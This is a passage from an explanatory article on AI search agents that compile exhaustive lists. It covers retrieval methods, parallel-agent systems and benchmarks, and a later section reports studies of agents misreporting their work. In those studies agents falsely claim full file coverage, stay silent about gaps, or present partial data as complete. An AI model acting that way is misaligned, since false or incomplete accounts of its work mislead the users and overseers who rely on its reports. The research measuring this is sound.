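4. A second search engine looks for passages that answer the question but differ from those in the query.
5. The program combines the passages kept from the first search with new ones from the second, up to 100 in all.

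Step 4 needs special training because this kind of search engine looks for passages similar in meaning to the query, so adding passages about Jeju Air would normally make it return more about Jeju Air. Qian and colleagues therefore trained the second engine to take a question and some of its correct passages as the query and return a different correct passage.

They tested the method on 1,000 questions with an average of about 14 answers each. The table shows the results with the best of their three search engines, which they had trained on similar questions. An answer counts as found if it appears anywhere in the 100 passages.

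| Method | Average searches | Answers found | Questions with every answer found | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 1 | 66.0% | 29.3% | 3.8 |
| RVR | 2 | 68.7% | 33.7% | 8.5 |
| Search-R1 agent | 2.9 | 61.0% | 27.0% | 42.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch agent | 16.4 | 58.1% | 21.3% | 344.7 |

The gain depends on the checking in step 2. When Qian and colleagues skipped it and took the top 50 passages from each search, the passages covered every answer for 28.5% of questions, slightly fewer than with one search. About two-thirds of the passages the checking model accepted contained no correct answer. With a perfect checker, the passages would have covered every answer for 36.3% of questions.

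The second search added few new answers because most of the correct passages it found repeated answers from the first. It returned an average of 26 further correct passages per question, but these contained only 0.72 new answers. Third and later rounds brought almost no further gain. When a perfect checker picked out passages with different answers, the results kept improving over five rounds.

The comparison with the two agents is less conclusive than the table makes it look. Their developers had trained them mainly for questions with one answer, and each search gave them only three or five passages. If an agent finished before collecting 100, the program filled the remaining places with results from the agent's last query, which may have concerned some narrow detail. The agents were also never asked for a list. The test shows that a second, well-aimed search can add a few percentage points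 with little extra work, but not that two searches generally find more than sixteen.

The method also helped on harder questions that combine conditions, such as which films are about bats but aren't superhero films. Recall rose from 26.6% to 30.5%, but the passages covered every answer for only 6.0% of the questions.

### Splitting a table among parallel agents

A single agent filling in a large table has to keep every result in one growing text. *A-MapReduce* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents. It is named after MapReduce, a method for splitting a large computation among many machines and merging the results.

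1. A manager agent makes a few searches to identify every row that the table needs.
2. It writes the rows into a grid with any details it already knows, and writes a question template with blanks for those details.
3. It divides the rows into batches. A batch can be a single row, all rows that share a value such as the year, or a group of the manager's own choosing.
4. Separate agents research the batches in parallel.
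5. The manager merges their results and requests another search for any cells that are still empty.

The system also records how it divided each table in earlier tasks and how good the result was, and turns these records into hints for similar requests.

Chen and colleagues compared the system with two others on WideSearch, using the same model, GPT-5-mini, in all of them.

| System | Item F1 | Row F1 | Minutes per task |
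|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents | 51.3% | 23.0% | 43.6 |
| Flash-Searcher | 55.0% | 34.4% | 20.1 |
| A-MapReduce without memory | 64.6% | 41.6% | 24.3 |
| A-MapReduce | 67.8% | 45.2% | 15.9 |

The version without memory is the fairer comparison, because the other systems had no record of earlier WideSearch tasks. The memory also depends on a quality score for each finished table, which is hard to obtain without the correct table. Even without memory, the system beat Flash-Searcher by almost ten points in item F1, but took about 20% longer.

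Extra spending doesn't explain all of the gain. In a separate test, removing the grid and the template lowered row F1 from 43.7% to 37.9% and raised the cost from $0.60 to $1.08 per task. Using more agents didn't always help. For a table of the ten richest people in each year from 2019 to 2024, the system first used 60 agents, one per row, which took 39 minutes, cost $1.56 and gave an item F1 of 0.76. With six agents, one per year, it took 32 minutes, cost $1.20 and scored 0.79.

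That table has exactly 60 rows, a number that can be worked out from the request. When the number is unknown, completeness depends on step 1. The manager's instructions are to fix the list of rows before calling the other agents, and to take the rows from one source. If that source omits Aero K, the agents will research the other airlines in detail but never look for Aero K. The final check would not catch the omission, because it looks for empty cells, not missing rows.

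The system seems to list more of the correct rows than competing systems. On DeepWideSearch, it reached a column F1 of 51.8%, compared with 42.1% for Flash-Searcher. Column F1 scores only the entries that identify each row. Part of the difference arises because the system identified the table's subject correctly more often, in 79.1% of runs versus 75.6%.

Using a newer model can matter more than organizing the search this way. In OpenRouter's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna had a higher item F1 on WideSearch after a single turn of searching than A-MapReduce did, although it used a different search engine.

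### Training a lead agent and its helpers

In A-MapReduce, the manager follows instructions on how to divide the work. *WIDESEEK-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to divide the work through reinforcement learning. The same small model, with 4 billion parameters, serves as both the lead agent and its helpers. The lead agent can't search. It has up to ten turns, and in each it can write tasks for up to ten helpers, which search in parallel for up to 20 turns each. Each helper has its own context and returns only its findings, so the lead agent's context doesn't fill up with search results.

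Training required many list questions with known answers, so Xu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write them. For each question, Gemini produced two answer tables independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the tables agreed on at least 90% of cells. This produced 20,000 questions for about ten cents each. However, if both tables omit the same obscure item, an agent that finds it during training loses points.

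During training, an attempt that doesn't produce a valid table earns nothing. Otherwise, the reward is

$$R = F_1 + 0.1 + 0.05\,b - p$$

where $F_1$ is the item F1 of the finished table, $b$ is 1 if any agent opened a page and 0 if not, and $p$ is a penalty of up to 0.1 for a very long reply. Training then works much as it does for single agents, except that the lead agent and all its helpers share the credit for an attempt. A helper that did its job well in a failed attempt therefore gets the blame along with the others.

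A lead agent could learn to call more and more helpers without improving the table. To discourage this, the training averaged over the agents in each attempt, so an attempt with 50 helpers counted no more than one with five. Half of the training questions were list questions and half had single answers. This mixture worked better than either kind alone.

Xu and colleagues also trained a single agent on the same questions. The table gives WideSearch scores and the average activity per task. The activity figures may come from different runs than the scores.

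| Version | Item F1 | Row F1 | Turns | Searches | Pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 20.1% | 3.0% | 9.5 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Single agent, trained | 28.1% | 6.5% | 7.0 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Team, untrained | 31.2% | 8.4% | 23.2 | 23.3 | 11.9 |
| Team, trained | 40.0% | 15.3% | 91.0 | 83.9 | 74.1 |

The trained team beat the trained single agent by 12 points, but it took 13 times as many turns and made 23 times as many searches, so the comparison can't show whether dividing the work is better than spending the same effort in another way. The single agent's best score over four attempts averaged 39.2%, almost the same as the team's average for one attempt, and four attempts would take about 28 turns, compared with the team's 91. But picking the best attempt requires already knowing the correct table, and Xu and colleagues didn't test merging the four attempts instead.

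The single agent could take 50 turns but averaged seven, even after training with a reward based mostly on F1. Training made it open more pages but send fewer queries. The same reward made the team search much more, so an F1 reward doesn't affect every agent in the same way. Telling a model to delegate may lead to longer searches because each helper starts with a small task and an empty context.

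Adding helpers works only if the lead agent can use their replies. As the number of helpers per turn rose to ten, the trained team kept improving, but the untrained team began to do worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that conflicting replies overwhelmed the untrained lead agent.

### A tree of search directions

Parallel agents can all follow the same obvious leads. *Hunt Globally* (Vinogradov, Vinogradova and colleagues, 2026) presents the Bioptic Agent, which records the directions it has tried and uses the results to choose the next one. It looks for experimental drugs that a pharmaceutical company or investor might want to buy or license. Many of these drugs appear first in local news or registries in languages other than English.

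The system arranges its search directions as a tree. For a request about RNA-targeting drugs for hepatitis B, one branch covers little-noticed programs in Asian and Pacific markets, and one of its sub-branches covers one type of drug in Japan and Taiwan. Each round of searching has six steps.

1. The system chooses a branch.
2. Search agents follow that branch, one in English and one in Chinese. They see every drug found so far.
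3. A validator, another language model with web search, checks each candidate against every condition in the request and gives evidence for its verdict.
4. A further agent merges duplicates. This matters because one drug can have a development code, a brand name and several spellings.
5. The program adds the new valid drugs to a permanent list and gives the branch a score.
6. A "coach" model reads the results, past queries and reasons for rejection, then writes three narrower directions under the branch.

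The score for a round is $r = p \times d$, where $p$ is the share of candidates that the validator accepted and $d$ is the number of new valid drugs. A branch that returns 10 candidates, of which 8 are valid and 6 of those are new, scores 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. Another that returns 40 candidates, of which 10 are valid and 8 of those are new, scores only 0.25 × 8 = 2. The rule favors branches that produce few wrong candidates, even if they find slightly fewer new drugs.

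To choose a branch, the system starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the sub-branch with the highest value of

$$\frac{W}{N} + 1.2\sqrt{\frac{\log N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

Here $W$ is the total score that the branch and its sub-branches have earned, $N$ is the number of visits to them, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the branch above. The first term favors branches that have scored well, and the second favors those with few visits. Untried branches always come first, so with three branches at the top of the tree, the formula makes no difference until the fifth round.

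Suppose one branch has averaged a reward of 5 over four visits, another earned 3 on its only visit, and the branch above them has had six visits. The bonus for few visits adds 0.8 to the first branch's average and 1.6 to the second's, giving values of 5.8 and 4.6, so the system returns to the first branch. The average grows with the number of drugs found, but the bonus does not, so the bonus hardly matters if one branch has found 15 new drugs and another 3.

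### A benchmark built backwards from local news

To avoid the bias of a reference list compiled by searching, Vinogradov and colleagues collected the answers first. They chose two to five news sources in each of ten regions and had search agents look through them in the local language. The agents used general phrases such as "phase I initiated" instead of the names of known drugs or companies. They found 1,255 drug programs, of which 798 remained after further checks and the removal of programs widely covered in English.

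For each selected drug, a language model then wrote a request that the drug would satisfy, without revealing its name. The requests were modeled on 48 real ones from investors and other professionals, and experts reviewed and edited them. The final test set has 22 requests, each with one drug known to satisfy it. Other drugs may also satisfy a request, but there is no complete list of them.

On this test, the Bioptic Agent had an F1 of 79.7%, compared with 59.2% for the best general-purpose system, Gemini 3.1 Deep Think. Both figures warrant caution because Vinogradov and colleagues mostly work for Bioptic, which sells the agent, and because this F1 isn't the standard measure.

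### What F1 means with one known answer

In the Bioptic test, recall is the share of requests for which the answer included the one known drug, and precision is the share of all listed drugs that a language model judged to fit their requests. In ordinary F1, precision and recall count the same correct items. Here they don't, so F1 doesn't measure how complete a list is. An F1 of 79.7% doesn't mean that the agent found about 80% of the matching drugs.

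| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioptic Agent | 73.0% | 87.7% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 63.6% | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 54.5% | 63.4% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.4% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 68.3% | 28.7% |

With 22 requests, the top two recall figures correspond to finding about 16 and 14 known drugs. A difference of two could easily be chance, since 16 out of 22 is consistent with a true rate from about 52% to 87%. Most of the gap in F1 comes from precision. If Deep Think had matched the Bioptic Agent's precision, its F1 would have been 73.7%.

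The recall figure would estimate the average share of each list that an agent found if the drugs had been chosen at random. But the selection favored drugs that are hard to find in English, so an agent may find a larger share of the full list than of these drugs. The selection also gives an advantage to systems that search in Chinese as well as English.

The Bioptic Agent had two further advantages. Its own validator decided whether each drug satisfied its request when the benchmark was built, so the validator should rarely reject the known drug during the test. The validator also seems to come from the same tuning process as the model that graded precision, so the Bioptic Agent could remove drugs that the grader was likely to reject. The other systems had no such filter. Removing wrong items is useful to a buyer, but a filter that resembles the grader can inflate the precision score. Experts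 who reviewed a sample of the drugs that the grader had accepted agreed with 88% of the verdicts.

The gap between the Bioptic Agent and GPT-5.2 is much harder to attribute to chance. The Bioptic Agent uses GPT-5.2 for its searches, yet it found about 16 of the known drugs, while GPT-5.2 alone found four. The Bioptic Agent also did far more work. A ten-round run uses 20 search agents, and the validator can make hundreds of web searches to check one candidate. Vinogradov and colleagues report running time but not total cost, so the test doesn't compare the systems at equal budgets.

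Two other comparisons better separate the effect of the method from that of extra effort. In one, GPT-5.2 repeatedly received the list of drugs found so far and an instruction to find more. It improved more slowly than the Bioptic Agent and leveled off at a lower F1, because it tended to return to similar sources. The other tested a version of the system that kept the coach, validator and merging of duplicates, but followed five directions per round without a tree and didn't assign agents to particular languages. This version did about as well as the full system for five rounds and then stopped improving, even though it had used 50 search agents after ten rounds, compared with the full system's 20. More search agents therefore can't explain the full system's later gains. But this version lacked both the tree and the dedicated Chinese searches, so either could explain why the full system kept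 finding new drugs.

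## Whether agents admit that a list is incomplete

Even with better search methods, agents usually leave items out, so users need to know how far they can trust a list. Suppose an agent finds seven of Korea's nine low-cost airlines. It can warn the user that others may exist, give the seven names without comment, or say the list is complete. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of files and called these three outcomes admission, omission and overclaiming.

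A user who gets a list of seven names will probably act differently depending on what the agent says about its completeness. A warning that names may be missing gives them a reason to keep looking, and a false claim that the list is complete gives them a reason to stop. If the agent says nothing, they have to guess. They can check each name on the list, but to find out what is missing they would have to repeat the search. *Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyst who asks an AI system to summarize the main complaints about a company's products. The analyst gets a polished paragraph and can't tell whether the system left out important sources.

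A warning that a list may be incomplete is useful only if it depends on how the search went. An agent that ends every list with "this may not be exhaustive" never claims too much, but its users can't tell which lists are complete. A good test therefore has to compare what the agent says with how much it looked at.

### Exhaustive search in ten collections

*MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tested whether agents can find every relevant answer in large document collections. The ten collections cover fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. They range from about 4,700 to 291,000 documents, according to the Cognitive Computation Group's *MExAS* dataset page. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, programs that let a model work with files and run commands.

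The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F1 of 64.4%. An agent could get that score on a single list by finding 47% of the items and including no wrong ones, or by finding every item but giving an answer that was more than half wrong.

Codex agents rarely acknowledged that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of a collection. Good queries can find every relevant document without the agent reading the whole collection, but an agent can't be sure that its queries did, and the low scores suggest that they often didn't.

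### Comparing an agent's report with the files it opened

Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five review tasks, each with 100 to 519 files. One task was to check 240 mathematical proofs, and another was to look for security problems in a billing service. The researchers asked the agents in the prompts to report how they had scoped their review. The eight proprietary models could fit all the files for any one task in their context windows.

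The researchers used the agents' logs to work out which files each one had seen.

1. Before the runs, they listed every line in the files, ignoring case, punctuation and spacing, and kept the lines that appear in only one file.
2. They recorded all the text that tools returned to the agent or to any helper agents it started.
3. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in that text. A file name or a command was not enough.
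4. If any file was untouched, another language model compared the agent's final report with the list of untouched files and classified the report as an admission, an omission or an overclaim.

The table shows the outcomes per 100 runs for eight of the models and the average for all twelve.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Falsely claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
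| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| All twelve models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

Claude Fable 5 touched every file more often than any other model, but at least 45% of its claims of full coverage were false. It made 39 false claims and at most 47 true ones, since it touched every file in 47 runs. Across all twelve models, at least 53% of such claims were false.

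In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs and said it had read all of them in full. Omissions can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it. Claude Opus 5 gave a much more useful report on the proofs. It said it had read 74 of the 240 line by line, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

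The three GPT-5.6 models, which ran in Codex, admitted that their list was incomplete in only 14 of their 219 incomplete runs. This fits Wolfson's finding about Codex agents. The three Claude models admitted it in 51 of 189 incomplete runs.

The test gives an agent credit for a whole file if it sees one unique line of it, so a stricter test would have counted more false claims. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one of these runs, GPT-5.6-sol said it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of the lines.

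Each task also contained one to four planted defects. Agents missed 32% of them when they had touched every file, 58% when they falsely claimed to have done so, and 77% when they admitted to the user that the review was incomplete. The last figure is the highest partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot.

In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to share the work with helper agents or prohibited them from doing so. With helpers, 195 of 600 runs were incomplete, compared with 342 of 600 without them. But the share of incomplete runs in which the agent overclaimed or didn't mention the gap was higher with helpers, at 94% compared with 81%. Helpers still reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, because many more runs were complete.

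Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, because a grader who can't see what the agent did may prefer a confident report to one that admits a gap. They didn't test this. They note, however, that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after this change and still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete runs.

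These rates come from long, tedious tasks that Smyth and colleagues designed to test thoroughness, after simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behavior. Serious cases seem to be much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The two results are compatible because the 2% is a share of all sessions, not just long reviews, and it excludes milder cases such as an unmentioned gap.

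### Gaps that the agent hasn't noticed

The agents that skipped files could have worked out from their own records which ones they had never opened. In other cases, an agent doesn't admit a gap because it hasn't noticed it. To study this, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made tools fail while four agents worked on 30 tasks with files, databases and a simulated web server. One fault returns only part of the data, without an error message. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

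Of the runs assigned this fault, 38.3% ended in a fabricated answer, 39.5% in a correct one, and 22.2% in an honest failure, where the agent said the data was unavailable or gave no result. Kaynar and colleagues use "fabricated" for any wrong or unsupported value that an agent states as fact. This includes the answer from the agent with half a sales table, which made up no data but presented a partial total as the full one.

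The 38.3% is a share of all 324 runs, including those in which the fault had no effect, for example because the tool returned only one row. The fault changed the data in 223 runs, so the rate among those could be as high as 56%.

Agents were much more honest when it was clear that something was missing. When the operating system refused them access to a file, they admitted failure in 78.1% of runs and fabricated an answer in 15.3%. Kaynar and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison in which the same tool failed at the same point and only the returned content differed. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

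Telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value lowered fabrication across all the faults from 17.3% to 13.7%. With partial data, however, the rate went from 38% to 40%, presumably because the agents thought they were already following the instruction. Having agents write out their reasoning before acting helped more. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, fabrication with partial data rose to 52%. Adding a stronger model to supervise the agents lowered fabrication with partial data only to 32.1%, because the supervisor usually stepped in after an error and partial data doesn't cause one.

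None of the four agents used a leading model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers least often, but it still did so in 27.2% of its runs with this fault.

Web search gives agents equally little sign of whether a list is complete. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Selvendran, 2026) points out that a search tool returns its best matches even when nothing in its index answers the query. An agent that looks for a tenth Korean low-cost airline will therefore get a page of results whether or not one exists.

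Selvendran took 557 questions, removed the passages that answered them from a collection of 21 million, and had the search tool return a refusal instead of irrelevant text. With a one-sentence refusal, two Qwen3 models declined to answer 97% of the time on average, up from 23%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead, and their rate of declining rose by only two percentage points. A product could not easily copy this method, because Selvendran knew which answers were missing. The refusals helped much less when software had to detect that an answer was missing.

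Song and colleagues found a similar weakness in their 25 models, which almost never declined to answer when they lacked the evidence. Both experiments used questions with short answers. A gap is easier to overlook in a list, because the agent always has something correct to report.

### How far these results apply to the open web

Smyth and Wolfson could calculate how much of a collection an agent had reviewed because they knew the collection's size. An evaluator can't do this for web searches because nobody knows how many pages are relevant to a request. The 39 false claims in 100 runs therefore don't establish a rate for web searches. Web agents may claim full coverage less often, since no one would believe that they had read the whole web, and may instead not mention that their list is incomplete.

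Checking an agent's report against its log works only in part here. If an agent says that it searched in Korean or consulted an official register, an evaluator can look for the query or the page in the log. A claim that the list is complete is harder to check. An evaluator can disprove it by restarting the agent and finding another valid airline, but finding none doesn't prove it. The agent has good grounds for the claim only if it found an authoritative source, such as a current register of every licensed airline.

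Agents that compile lists from the open web probably also tend to give misleading reports of unfinished work, either by not mentioning a gap or by claiming full coverage. This tendency appeared in all twelve models and across quite different tasks, though none of these experiments measured it on such lists.

### What an honest report would contain

An honest report of a web search can't state what percentage of the relevant pages the agent read. It can include the queries, the sources that the agent read or failed to reach, and an estimate of what remains. For the airlines, an agent might write:

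> I found seven airlines. Two English searches found five and six, with four in common, which suggests a total of about eight. The true total may be higher, because both searches were more likely to find well-known airlines. I did not search in Korean or check an official register.

The estimate is too low, since there are nine airlines, but the user learns that the list is probably incomplete and where to look next. The agent that named only Harvard and Yale warned the user much more vaguely, by mentioning the lists it "could verify". It could have said that it had never looked up the United States ranking.

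An agent should present its estimate of the total as a minimum, whether it bases the estimate on the overlap between searches or on the items it found only once. An agent that has made only one search has nothing to compare and should say that it can't estimate the total.

*PARIS* (2026), which presents a group of agents that carry out literature reviews, describes one of their searches, including its gaps. The agents sent 32 queries to three databases of research papers and found 123 papers. They skipped a fourth database because it rejected their requests and a fifth because they had no access key. For most queries to the largest source, they captured only the first five or six records because their tool cut the responses short. Anyone who needs a fuller review can start with the two skipped databases and the uncaptured results from the largest source. The agents also discarded off-topic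 records without logging them, so nobody can check whether they threw out anything relevant.

The program that runs the agent should write the list of queries and sources, rather than the model, because Smyth and colleagues found that models often misreport what they have read. The program already has this information and can attach it to the answer. *A Demo of Interactive Thematic Data Collection on the Live Web* (West and Dragut, 2026) presents a system that does something similar. It collects web pages on a theme and lets users export the query history, search statistics and the pages it found.

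If several agents searched, a report might also mention that they agreed. Chang and Zhang show that agreement among any number of agents is not evidence that the list is complete, because they may all have missed the same items.
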